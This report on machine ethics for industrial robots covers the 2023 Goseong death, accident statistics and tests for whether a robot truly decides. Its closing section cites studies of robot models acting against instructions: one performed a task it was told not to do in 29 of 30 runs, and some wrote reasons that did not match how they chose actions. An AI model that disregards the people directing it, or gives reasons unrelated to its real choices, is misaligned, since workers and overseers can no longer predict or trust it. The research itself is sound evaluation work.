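# Ethical Decision Situations for Industrial and Autonomous Robots

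## What industrial robots sense and decide, and what machine ethics is

Industrial robots are reprogrammable, automatically controlled manipulators that factories and warehouses use to lift, pack, weld and assemble. They can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile base. Most collect some information about their surroundings, such as whether a box is on the belt or a person is standing close, and start, stop or change a movement accordingly. Since those movements can injure or kill, philosophers and engineers have asked whether choosing a movement is ever an ethical decision and, if so, whose decision it is.

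An accident in South Korea is a good starting case, partly because reports of it disagree. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot arm gripped a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. The accident happened at a plant in the southern county of Goseong that packs bell peppers for export, where the robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a robotics company and had come to check the robot's sensor before a test run.

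Early reports said that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* attributed this account to the Goseong police, and the BBC's *Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea* gave a similar one from the Yonhap news agency. By Thursday the police were giving a different account. Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, for the Associated Press, reported that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine, though officers were still looking for defects and design faults. The head of investigations, Kang Jin-gi, said that the robot had no artificial intelligence and simply moved boxes onto pallets. Another officer, speaking anonymously and without authorisation, said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". He said that security video showed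 the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had likely set it off.

The reports also conflict on smaller details. The BBC puts the accident on Wednesday and says the man worked for the arm's manufacturer, while Kim puts it on Tuesday and says he worked for a company that installs robots. The BBC also reports that trouble with the sensor had already delayed the test run by two days, so a technical fault remains possible. No later police finding, prosecution or court ruling appears to be public, so the statements from that week remain the latest account of the cause. The unnamed officer's version is probably the better one, since it came later and drew on video, but it is still one person's early interpretation.

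The difference between the two versions matters because a robot can confuse a man with a box only if it has a function for telling them apart and that function gives the wrong answer. A machine that registers only whether something occupies the pick position has no such function. If the officer was right, the sensor detected a box because there was a box, and the man holding it made no difference to what the machine computed. That may well be worse for safety, but it is not a misjudgement about a person, and headlines about a robot's mistake suggest more processing than took place.

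### How many robots, and how many deaths

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which the International Federation of Robotics released in September 2026, estimates that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during 2025, 59% of them in China. South Korea installed about 30,000 and remained the fourth-largest market. The federation, an industry association, gathers data from nearly all suppliers, directly or through national associations, and uses it to estimate how many robots are still running at the end of the year.

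Deaths are few compared with those numbers. South Korean accident statistics reported by Asia Business Daily list 355 people killed or injured by industrial robots from 2011 to 2020, of whom 29 died. The machine caught or pinched the victim in just over half of the cases, and collisions made up another third. For the United States, The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* cites a study that counted at least 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the fatal incidents, and many of the victims were near a robot undergoing maintenance when it struck them. The man in Goseong fits that pattern. Someone who inspects or repairs a robot often has to stand in the space that its program treats as empty.

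### From sensor to movement

A robot's controller, the computer that runs it, works in a loop. Sensors turn something physical into a signal, such as whether a light beam arrives, how many nanoseconds a laser pulse takes to return, or an array of pixel values from a camera chip. The controller interprets the signal as a statement that the rest of the program can use, such as "object at pick point" or "nearest obstacle at 1.4 metres". It then selects one of its available actions (pick, wait, slow down, stop), and the motors carry it out. The sensors register how the movement changed the scene, and the loop runs again, often many times a second.

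Sensing, interpreting, recording and reporting are informational functions, while selecting an action is the decision function. The distinction matters because each kind of function can fail while the other works. A robot may detect a person correctly but continue at full speed because nobody programmed it to do otherwise. It may also fail to detect a person and select an action that would be appropriate in an empty aisle.

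Two American deaths illustrate this. NIOSH's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform*, a case report from the US occupational safety institute, describes the death of a 23-year-old at a meat packing plant who apparently stepped onto a conveyor to get a better view of a repair. His foot tripped a light sensor, and a computer-controlled platform came down on him. The technician had switched off the conveyor, but nobody had locked out the whole system (cut the power and secured it so it could not come back on), so the sensors and platform were still live. Nothing indicates that the sensor malfunctioned. It registered a blocked beam, which the program presumably treated as a load.

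The sensing problem in the other case was more basic. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a fatality report in an online safety library, describes a water-bottling company that used laser-guided driverless forklifts. Strips of plastic torn from pallet wrapping often obstructed their sensors. In December 2015, the raised forks of one vehicle came down on a 45-year-old dock coordinator and killed him. Whether or not the plastic contributed to his death, a vehicle with obstructed sensors selects its movements using bad information, and a better selection rule would not fix that.

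### Three machines

Because real robots vary so much, this report uses the same three examples throughout. They are simplified and invented, and do not reconstruct any particular product or accident. They roughly follow a distinction that safety specialists already make. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes traditional industrial robots, which cages and cells keep away from workers, from newer ones that share a workspace with people.

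Machine A is a palletising arm with a fixed program and a presence sensor that shines a beam of light across the pick position. If something blocks the beam and the pallet has room, the arm runs its pick-and-place routine; otherwise it waits. Machine A is close to the Goseong robot as the police described it.

Machine B is a collaborative arm, an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people without a fence. A scanner measures the distance *d* to the nearest object, and engineers have set two limits, an outer one *d*₁ and an inner one *d*₂. The rule for the arm's speed is then:

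- full speed when *d* > *d*₁
- reduced speed when *d*₂ < *d* ≤ *d*₁
- stop when *d* ≤ *d*₂

The stop is a safety function, meaning a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Machine B protects people without recognising them, because its arm stops whether a person or a trolley is inside the inner limit. Stopping for trolleys reduces production somewhat, but it removes the risk of a fatal accident caused by mistaking a person for an object.

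Machine C is a mobile robot that picks goods from warehouse shelves. It works from camera images, and its behaviour comes from training, in which a program adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody wrote the resulting rule line by line. The engineers know the examples and the test results, but they cannot simply read off how the robot will respond to an unfamiliar scene. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists AI and autonomy first and reports that robots which use AI to work independently are becoming more common.

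| Machine | Signal | Interpretation | Actions available | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, palletising arm | Light beam | Blocked or clear | Pick, wait | Programmers wrote it |
| B, collaborative arm | Distance scan | Metres to nearest object | Full speed, reduced speed, stop | Engineers set the limits |
| C, mobile picking robot | Camera images | Scores for "person", "box" and so on | Drive, steer, reach, slow, stop | Training on data |

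The interpretation column slightly oversimplifies machine C. In some designs, a network produces scores, say 0.7 for "box" and 0.3 for "person", and a separate step turns them into a movement. Somebody has to choose how high the score for "person" must be before the robot stops. In other designs, a single network turns the image directly into a movement, and it may be hard to tell where in the network the informational function ends and the decision function begins.

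If the man from Goseong approached machine A carrying a box, he would break its beam, and the arm would start its pick if the pallet had room. Machine B would slow as he approached and stop before he was within reach, provided that the scanner covered the spot where he was standing and the engineers had set *d*₂ wide enough for the arm to stop in time. Machine C's network would probably give "person" a high score if its training examples included many people carrying boxes, but it might not if they showed boxes only on shelves and belts.

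All three machines have a decision function in the thin sense that the controller selects among possible actions, even if machine A has only two. That alone does not make the selection ethically relevant.

### Machine ethics and the ethics of people

In September 2026 another man died in Goseong county, in an unrelated accident at a food factory. 이 (2026), in *고성 오뚜기 관계사 공장서 노동자 끼임 사망 사고…경찰 등 조사*, reported in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that workers had stopped a palletising robot during a test to deal with a problem. By the company's account, they then cleared the area and restarted the machine without noticing that a contract worker was still inside, tidying products on a pallet. He died four days later. 최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reported for the broadcaster KNN that labour ministry investigators had found no locks or warning tags on the equipment, and that the man normally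 drove a forklift.

We can discuss that case without a theory of robot decisions because people made the choices that call for moral judgement: to restart, to leave the locks off, and perhaps to send a forklift driver into a robot cell at all. These choices belong to the ethics of the people who design, build, sell and use robots, which writers often call robot ethics.

Machine ethics is the study of the morality of machines' own choices. Researchers in the field ask which moral standards, if any, a machine should apply in choosing an action, whether ethical theories developed for humans suit machines, and whether some choices should never be left to a machine. The writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 magazine article, and in 2005 researchers held their first symposium on building machines that apply moral standards.

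The border between the two fields roughly matches the one between design time, when people build and configure a robot, and run time, when it operates. Machine B shows why people argue over it. An engineer who picks a small *d*₂ to keep the line moving makes a moral choice at design time. When the arm later fails to stop for someone standing just outside that limit, it applies the engineer's number, so a sceptic can fairly ask what is left for machine ethics to study. That objection looks strong for machines A and B. It is weaker for machine C, because no engineer chose its response to a particular scene, although people did choose the training data, the tests and when the robot went into service.

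### Some ethical vocabulary

An ethical decision situation is one in which the options affect someone's interests or rights and moral reasons bear on the choice. A moral agent is something that can act rightly or wrongly, like an ordinary adult. A moral patient is something whose interests count when others act. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, while the worker beside machine B is both. The robot arm is presumably not a moral patient, and philosophers dispute whether any robot could be a moral agent. Researchers call machines built to take moral considerations into account in their own choices "artificial moral agents", but using the term doesn't settle that dispute.

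Moral theories differ over what makes an action right. Utilitarians hold that the right action has the best overall balance of benefit over harm, counting everyone's interests equally. On that view, the engineer setting *d*₂ should weigh the injuries that a wider limit prevents against its drawbacks, including the chance that workers tired of needless stops will switch the scanner off.

Duty-based (deontological) theories hold that some actions are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would produce a better overall outcome. For example, a worker may have a right not to be exposed to serious risk merely to fill pallets faster, and no gain in output would override that right.

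Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a careful, honest and just person would do. This question is easier to apply to an engineer or a shift supervisor than to a robot arm. For example, a conscientious supervisor counts the people who have come out of the robot cell before restarting it.

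## Finding the functions that raise an ethical question

Most of what an industrial robot does raises no ethical question. It counts boxes, adjusts its grip and plans a path across an empty cell, and how it does these things makes nobody better or worse off. To find the exceptions, an analyst needs a full list of the robot's functions and a test to apply to each.

### Listing and testing

The list should start from the outputs that reach people, such as a movement, a warning light, a message on a supervisor's screen or a line in a log file. Next to each output, the analyst writes down what else the controller could have produced at that moment, then follows the output to the last person it affects, who may be someone the designers never considered. Machine B's scanner is there to slow the arm, but if the controller also stores the time of every stop, a manager can compare those times with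 the shift roster and see who keeps walking up to the arm. The list should therefore also include "records who interrupts production".

Functions can also go wrong or do more than people expect. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique that safety engineers use to find physical hazards. Participants take one function at a time and ask what would follow if the robot performed it more or less than its user expects, earlier or later, in the opposite way, in addition to something else, or never. For machine B's stop, "late" could mean that the arm halts after it has hit someone, and "more" could mean that it stops so often that workers switch off its scanner. For an error log, "more" could mean that it records names when workers expected only fault counts, and "late" could mean that a worker first hears of a mistake months afterwards, when she can no longer explain it.

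Menon and colleagues tried the method on Ari, a humanoid robot that helps people at home. One of its functions was to offer a video call with a relative when the user seemed lonely. Using the guide word "more" alone, the participants identified seven ethical hazards for this function, and they thought they would probably have missed three of them otherwise. However, the participants were the paper's five authors, and the exercise shows that the guide words help generate ideas, but not that they help find the most important hazards.

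The method considers every hazard from the user's point of view, which seems right for factories too. An engineer may know that a camera stores nothing, but a worker who believes it films her all day still has a complaint about how the company introduced it.

For each function, the analyst then asks:

- Whose interests or rights does the output touch?
- Do the available options treat those people differently?
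- Does a moral reason bear on the choice, beyond efficiency?

The robot is in an ethical decision situation if the output affects somebody's interests and the answers to the other two questions are both yes. Otherwise, the function comes off the list. "Beyond efficiency" needs some care, because moral reasons and savings often favour the same choice. Preventing injuries saves a company money, but it would still matter if injuries cost the company nothing. By contrast, the only reason to take the shorter of two empty aisles is efficiency.

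The answers also depend on the situation. Stopping machine B for a trolley affects only the owner, who loses a little output, but stopping it for a person could also prevent an injury to that person's ribs.

The following table applies the questions to eight functions, some of which only fairly advanced robots have. A separate check is needed to determine whether a particular robot selects among the options or only carries out someone else's choice.

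| Function | Whose interests or rights? | Do the options treat them differently? | Moral reason beyond efficiency? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a person | Anyone near the robot | Not until a later step uses the label | None, since the label is simply correct or incorrect | Fails on its own |
| Stopping | The person in the arm's path | Yes, unhurt or injured | Avoiding injury | Passes, with an obvious answer |
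| Releasing a trapped worker | The worker, perhaps a rescuer | Yes, each movement carries its own danger | Avoiding further injury | Passes |
| Choosing between conflicting commands | Whoever gave them, and people nearby | Usually only in trivial ways | Usually none | Usually fails |
| Setting the pace | Workers who load or empty the robot | Yes, more or less strain and rest | Health, consent | Passes if a person has to keep up |
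| Sharing out work | Everyone on the team | Yes, some get the worse jobs | Fairness | Passes |
| Recording a worker's errors | The worker | Yes, a named record, an anonymous one or none | Privacy, fair treatment | Passes |
| Reporting a hidden product defect | Customers, and the worker who caused it | Yes, silence helps one and exposes the other | Honesty, avoiding harm | Passes if the defect matters to the buyer |

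Detection doesn't itself raise an ethical question, because the network or sensor produces a label rather than choosing how to treat anyone, and the only standard for a label is accuracy. Detection still matters morally. Machine C's threshold for "person" determines the balance between missed people and needless stops, but whoever set the threshold made that ethical choice at design time.

Most conflicting commands are too minor to raise an ethical question. If two workers want different pallets loaded first, the robot follows a queue. A conflict raises an ethical question when it affects someone's safety or rights, for example when one worker tells the robot to resume while another, whose sleeve is in the gripper, tells it to stop.

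Releasing a trapped worker is probably the hardest entry. Suppose an arm has pinned a man against a conveyor, as in Goseong. Stopping the motors may leave the arm pressing on his chest. Backing the arm away relieves the pressure but could drag him along, and opening the gripper could drop its load on him. Usually one of these options is the least bad, so the choice is difficult but isn't a moral dilemma, which is an ethical decision situation where every option breaks some moral requirement. It would come closer to a dilemma if the only way to free him were to swing the arm into a second worker.

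### Is this more than safety engineering?

In *Towards Industrial Robots with Human Like Moral Responsibilities*, Çürüklü, Dodig-Crnkovic and Akan (2010) proposed that future intelligent industrial robots should have moral responsibilities towards their human colleagues. Their two-page conference paper starts from robots that share a workbench with people, where they think current safety measures fall short. They argue that implementing moral responsibility is "radically different from standard safety measures".

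This is hard to reconcile with their opening concession that robots cannot take moral responsibility. They were most likely describing a goal for designers. Two of them, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, explain it better in a later and longer paper, *Robots - Ethical by Design*. They use the term "functional responsibility" for what a robot has when it carries out a morally significant task within a larger organisation. Designers, manufacturers, maintenance staff and users keep their own responsibilities.

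The authors argue for going beyond ordinary safety measures because a fenced cell protects people by keeping them away from the robot, which is impossible once they work together. They had built a robot with a camera above its gripper that took spoken commands and answered aloud, and they expected that an expert robot might one day lead a mixed team. They also think that only very simple machines essentially do what their programmers told them to. They argue that an adaptive robot can achieve safety partly through its own behaviour, by detecting risks, avoiding them and learning from experience.

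On the opposing view, a well-specified safety function leaves nothing moral to decide. In *Where Are We At?*, a review of the ethics of human-robot collaboration, Callari, Oostveen and colleagues (2023) describe a related position that robots are sophisticated machines and the ethics of robotics resembles applied engineering ethics. On this view, the moral decisions are how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and people make them before the robot starts. Once machine B is running, its rule contains exactly one response to an object inside *d*₂.

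Safety engineers can add that they already deal with bad decisions by machines. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. Another argument for fixed rules is practical, since people who work beside a robot arm need to know what it will do. If the controller could override a stop whenever its calculations favoured finishing the lift, the arm would be harder to predict and probably more dangerous.

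The safety engineers seem right about detecting, stopping and most conflicts between commands. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü suggest comparing a robot without ethical capacity to an equivalent robot with it. In machine B's case, both would stop at the inner limit. If the ethical version ever did something else there, its engineers would presumably want to find and remove the cause.

Releasing a trapped worker is harder for engineers to specify, because the usual fallback of stopping may not be safe. They could still set a fixed sequence, such as cutting the force, holding position and calling for help. That sequence would be wrong for some bodies in some positions, but a robot working out its own response from the same poor sensor data might do no better.

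The safety view does not cover sharing work or recording errors, because safety functions exist to prevent injury. A robot can give the same person all the tedious jobs, or send her error count to her manager, without injuring anyone. The safety view covers only part of setting the pace. A safety limit can rule out speeds that damage people's backs, but below that limit there is a range in which a faster pace is still worse for the worker.

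A defender of the view could reply that engineers should specify these functions too. This works well for recording, because a rule against storing names settles most of the matter in advance. Sharing out work is harder to specify, because a fair allocation today depends on who did the heavy lifting yesterday and who has just come back from an injury. Even so, people could write down what counts as fair and let the robot apply it.

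So Çürüklü and colleagues are right that some functions raise questions beyond safety engineering, but these are mostly not the functions they start from. They describe the biggest worry as humans losing control and robots running amok, and guards, limits and stops address that fairly well. Their claim that the implementation has to be radically different looks weaker. Fair allocation and privacy need different rules from a protective stop, but a designer can often express them as limits, priorities and permissions. The claim would be more convincing for a robot like machine C in a setting so varied that nobody could list the situations beforehand.

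### What the accident records contain

If factory robots often faced moral dilemmas, reports of deaths and injuries should show some trace of them. The count of 41 American deaths mentioned earlier comes from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched the descriptions in a federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 cases, the robot made contact with the victim while moving under its own power. In 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions specified the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and in 12 of those it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

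One of the earliest documented deaths fits that pattern of someone being inside the cell with the power on. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a die-cast operator who was pinned against a "safety pole" by a hydraulic robot in 1984. He had 15 years' experience, and many at the company considered him among the best at working with its two robots. For traditional robots like that one, Layne recommends guarded cells, complete power shutdown and lockout, none of which requires the robot to weigh one consideration against another.

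South Korean records show a similar pattern, though with a larger share of accidents during normal production. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, generally during an irregular task such as removing a foreign object without stopping the machine properly. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns, and unexpected activation of the robot made up over 60%. Sensor and signal errors were more frequent in the later reports, which may be an early effect of robots' growing dependence on sensing.

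Nonfatal injuries are more varied. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The authors call for guards and for collision avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet.

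The largest dataset covers mostly minor injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) started with 2,399 possible claims and kept 1,076 after three reviewers read each description. About 76% of those involved people working in collaboration with a robot, a broad category that includes ordinary welding and material handling. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so its controller was not selecting anything. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible, but they did not test what caused the decline.

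None of the categories in these five analyses describes a robot that had to harm one person to spare another. This is only limited evidence that such dilemmas don't occur, because the people who coded the reports were not looking for them. The Ohio descriptions are also only one to three sentences long, and such a short account of how a worker got hurt will rarely mention what else the controller could have done. Still, in most of the situations these studies describe, the robot clearly should have been off or should have stopped.

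Of the functions in the records, releasing a trapped worker comes closest to posing a hard choice. Running machinery caught or compressed the victim in 25 of the 41 deaths Layne reports, and in 191 of the 369 accidents in Korea. We can't tell from these figures how many of these people a better release function would have saved. In the first American case, in 1979, the robot kept working after its arm struck a man, and nobody found him for half an hour.

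Injuries caused by the pace of work are harder to identify in the claims. Overexertion accounted for 222 of the Ohio claims, but that category includes both repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts and lifting the robot's own components, so the total doesn't show how often the machine's speed caused the injury.

### Hazards without an injury report

Accident reports don't cover robots that allocate work unfairly or keep records of a worker's mistakes for too long, so they can't be used to judge whether those functions matter. Ordinary risk assessments may also miss them. Lee and colleagues examined three assessments from Korean electronics manufacturing. Together they listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical, and no assessment evaluated the operators' personal circumstances. Three assessments are a small sample, but a team working from a checklist of mechanical and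 electrical hazards could easily overlook privacy.

British Standard BS 8611 gives such a team a longer checklist. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, in April 2016 and a revision in 2023. According to *RoboTed* (2020), it was almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. It defines an ethical hazard as anything that could cause ethical harm, and ethical risk as the likelihood of that harm, given how often and how severely the hazard affects people. Its societal hazards include loss of trust, deception, breaches of privacy, addiction, loss of employment and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were a person). *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes adding others, including weak security and the lack of data logs for investigating accidents.

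Some of these issues fit a companion robot better than a palletising arm. Privacy, trust and jobs apply to factories with little change. Deception could too, if a company told workers that a camera was only for safety and then used it to time them.

The standard also bears on the dispute about safety engineering. BSI (2023) treats ethical hazards as the broader category, with physical hazards implying ethical ones and safety features forming part of ethical design, but it leaves the safety elements to safety standards. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) explains that designers follow the principles of an existing machinery safety standard: they identify hazards, assess the risks and reduce them until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". This is more evidence that the subject is wider than safety, though the method can stay much the same.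 The standard offers only guidance, so no manufacturer can claim that its robot complies.

One of its principles is that a robot should pose no higher ethical risk than a human operator performing the same action. This is a sensible minimum for stopping, but it is less helpful for recording errors, because the robot and the human may not be doing the same thing, and few workers would regard the two as equivalent. A supervisor who walks past twice a day notices a few mistakes and forgets most of them, while a robot at the same bench can store every mistake, with the time, for as long as the company keeps the file.

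Callari and colleagues describe worker monitoring as a central ethical issue for collaborative robots in manufacturing. Sensors and robots record how people perform, individually and together with the machine, and the data go to middle and senior management. They argue that companies need to be clear about why they monitor performance, as well as meeting data protection rules on consent. They list other concerns that fit the table, including anxiety and burnout among people who work with the robots, and the loss or transformation of jobs. They also find that researchers have done rather little work on the ethical questions facing shop-floor workers, so there is much less data on these concerns than on the accidents.

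A robot's position in the team may matter as much as its sensors. Onnasch, Jürgensohn and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-ethical aspects of human-robot-interaction*, reviewed the literature and published experiments for Germany's federal occupational safety institute. They identified the hierarchy between robot and human, the robot's autonomy and its form as variables that affect people's emotions, sense of responsibility and acceptance of the robot. A robot that sets the pace or assigns tasks has taken over part of a supervisor's role, even if it looks like any other robot arm.

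Monitoring can also weaken a safety function. Suppose the log of machine B's stops ends up in a worker's performance record. She then has a reason to avoid triggering the scanner, perhaps by reaching in quickly from a side it doesn't cover instead of stopping the arm to clear a jam. An engineer who examines only the stop will miss this problem, and so may a lawyer who examines only the log. Menon and colleagues allow for this by applying their guide words to combinations of functions as well as to single ones. For a robot that both protects and records people, stopping and recording are a good pair to try first.

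## Checking that the robot makes the decision

A robot's function can affect people in morally important ways even when the robot doesn't choose the action. A supervisor may have picked it from a menu, or an engineer may have fixed it years before the robot went into use. To call an action the robot's decision, an analyst must make five assumptions about the robot and can check each one.

| Assumption | Practical check | Sign that it fails |
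|---|---|---|
| More than one action was possible | Feed the controller different sensor readings and record its commands | The command never changes, or the hardware can't carry out the alternative in time |
| The robot's data represent the feature that matters morally | Compare two scenes that differ only in that feature | The controller holds the same values for both |
| The selection depends on those data | Change those data and nothing else | The robot does the same thing anyway |
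| A standard that people can state compares the options | Write the standard down and use it to predict choices in new cases | The predictions fail, or nobody can write it down |
| No person makes the choice in between | Trace everything that happens between the sensor reading and the movement | The movement waits for someone to choose it |

Here, a different command counts as possible if different readings would have led to it, because most controllers would issue the same command again given exactly the same readings. When a heavy arm is moving at full speed ten centimetres from someone's head, there may be no command that prevents the impact, so the analyst should look at the last moment when a command could have prevented it.

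In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino similarly divide a robot's processing into obtaining information, analysing it, generating alternatives, selecting one and performing it. They regard generating and selecting alternatives as the key stages for ethics. In their view, a machine that can only ever make one decision has no meaningful autonomy, even if it needs no outside input. They credit the collaborative robot Baxter with some autonomy, but say that it can't make complex decisions or handle unpredictable situations.

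Before checking the data, the analyst has to name the feature that matters. This is the presence of a person for an arm that might hit someone, and probably the worker's identity for an error log. If the log stores only times and stations, and a manager matches them with the shift roster to identify a worker, then the manager has singled that worker out, not the robot.

Checking whether a person has to approve the robot's action can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a worker has to approve every lift but approves 400 an hour, each within half a second, and has never refused one. She formally makes the choice, but judging by the log, the controller seems to make it in practice. The analyst should look at how long she had to decide, what she could see and whether refusing would have stopped the arm.

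### Machines A, B and C

Machine A can pick or wait, so more than one action is possible. But it fails the data requirement because its presence sensor has no "person" category, so its selection can't depend on whether a person is there.

The designer of machine A therefore made the ethical decision about people near it. The designer chose a sensor that can't distinguish a person from a carton, which settled how the arm would treat anyone at the pick position and left that person's safety to fences and shutdown procedures. This may have been reasonable if the fences were good. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* makes the general point that arguably all autonomous systems implicitly reflect their designers' values, even systems not designed with ethics in mind.

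Machine B is a mixed case. Its data represent distance, which matters here as a proxy for the risk that the arm will hit someone. The selection clearly depends on this distance, because moving an object across *d*₂ stops the arm, and nobody intervenes. The standard is also easy to state, but it rests on a comparison of injuries with lost output that the engineers made when they set the limits. So it is fair to say that machine B decides to stop at a given moment, but it would be misleading to add that it decides a worker's safety is worth the delay.

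Machine C could satisfy all five assumptions if a separate step turns its scores into movements. Engineers can show the network a carton on a stand and the same carton in someone's hands, compare the scores for "person", and then change that score manually to see whether the robot stops. They can also read the threshold. If a single network turns images directly into movements, engineers have no such score or threshold to inspect.

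### When nobody can read the rule

Recent research on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, deals with that harder design. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) says that methods for interpreting these networks fall far short of those in classical robotics, where engineers have explicit models of the robot's motion and control. Engineers can still feed such a robot different inputs and trace whether a person stepped in, but the other three checks become much harder.

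The best-studied of these problems is whether the selection depends on the right data, though the studies mostly use simulated household objects. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that succeed in over 90% of the tasks in a standard benchmark. One instruction was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers swapped the bottle for a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

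*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also reports that models carried on with the original task after researchers replaced the target in the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received the instructions completed 44.6% of the test tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did. An observer watching the second model succeed could not have told how little the instructions contributed.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) shows why an analyst should check separately whether the data represent a feature and whether the selection depends on it. A simple classifier trained on the internal values of five models identified with over 99% accuracy which type of instruction each model had received. The networks contained this information, but four of the five models gave it less weight than the camera images whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. When the researchers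 told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, as a factory worker might shout at a robot not to lift, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

The results depend on the task and the model. When the same scene allowed several tasks, π0.5 succeeded 92.6% of the time with the instruction and 5.8% without it, so it was using the instruction. One version of another model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 runs without an instruction. An engineer therefore has to repeat the check for each robot and each kind of situation.

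It is also hard to establish what an internal value represents. Grant and colleagues recorded values from π0.5 while a real arm did one task, then copied them into the network during another. Copying from the first task to the second made the arm switch to the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction, and copying the opposite way did so in 18 of 26. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the copied values, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials; without them, it found the moved object. The values strongly affected the movement, but they seem to have represented the object's position more than the object itself. Someone who finds a value in machine C that rises when people are near should check whether it depends on the people or just on the part of the aisle where they usually stood in the training images.

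These experiments mostly concern instructions and objects, and there has been less evidence about how robots treat people. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, observe that earlier safety tests were largely about avoiding inanimate obstacles on a table, and they add tasks with human hands holding objects and with stand-ins for people. A test in which a robot avoids a mug doesn't show whether it would treat a hand any differently.

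*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most useful design for this purpose. It pairs a safe scene with a dangerous one that requires nearly the same movement, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. A robot may fail at the socket because it is clumsy, so the researchers check at the slot whether it can make the movement. They also record how far the robot gets, because one that drops the object just short of the socket hasn't refused. They trained four models on safe demonstrations only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. Their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they failed to represent the danger or represented it without using it, but in either case they can't be said to have weighed it.

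Looking inside the network could help distinguish between those explanations. In one method, activation patching, engineers run the network on the original instruction and on an altered one, copy one layer's internal values from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared this with a faster approximation. The two methods agreed closely for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089), so engineers who relied on the approximation for π0.5 could have picked out the wrong layers. Wulff and Cangelosi also stress that their tests show that the instruction influences the movement, but not that the robot interprets it correctly.

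Stating the standard is the remaining problem. In training the two models that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, a program takes a demonstrated movement *x*₁ and random noise *x*₀ and mixes them:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t x*₁, with *t* between 0 and 1

The network takes the mixture of noise and demonstration, the images and the instruction as input, and predicts the direction *v* from the noise *x*₀ to the demonstration *x*₁. Training reduces the average of ‖*v* − (*x*₁ − *x*₀)‖², the squared error of that prediction. This standard is explicit, but it measures resemblance to the demonstrations. It has no term for injury and doesn't compare stopping with continuing. If the robot avoids people, that is because the people giving the demonstrations did, or because of something else in its training.

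Some models write out reasons before they move, but those reasons may not show how the model made its decision. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasons that improve performance from reasons that reflect how the model selected its action. They had a person judge 200 examples from a driving model before and after further training. The planned path often improved even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse. A stricter test is to replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning and see whether the car turns. They describe this test but consider it impractical to use in training. *Do What You Say* (2025) finds a different mismatch, in which the written plan is often fine but the movements fail to carry it out.

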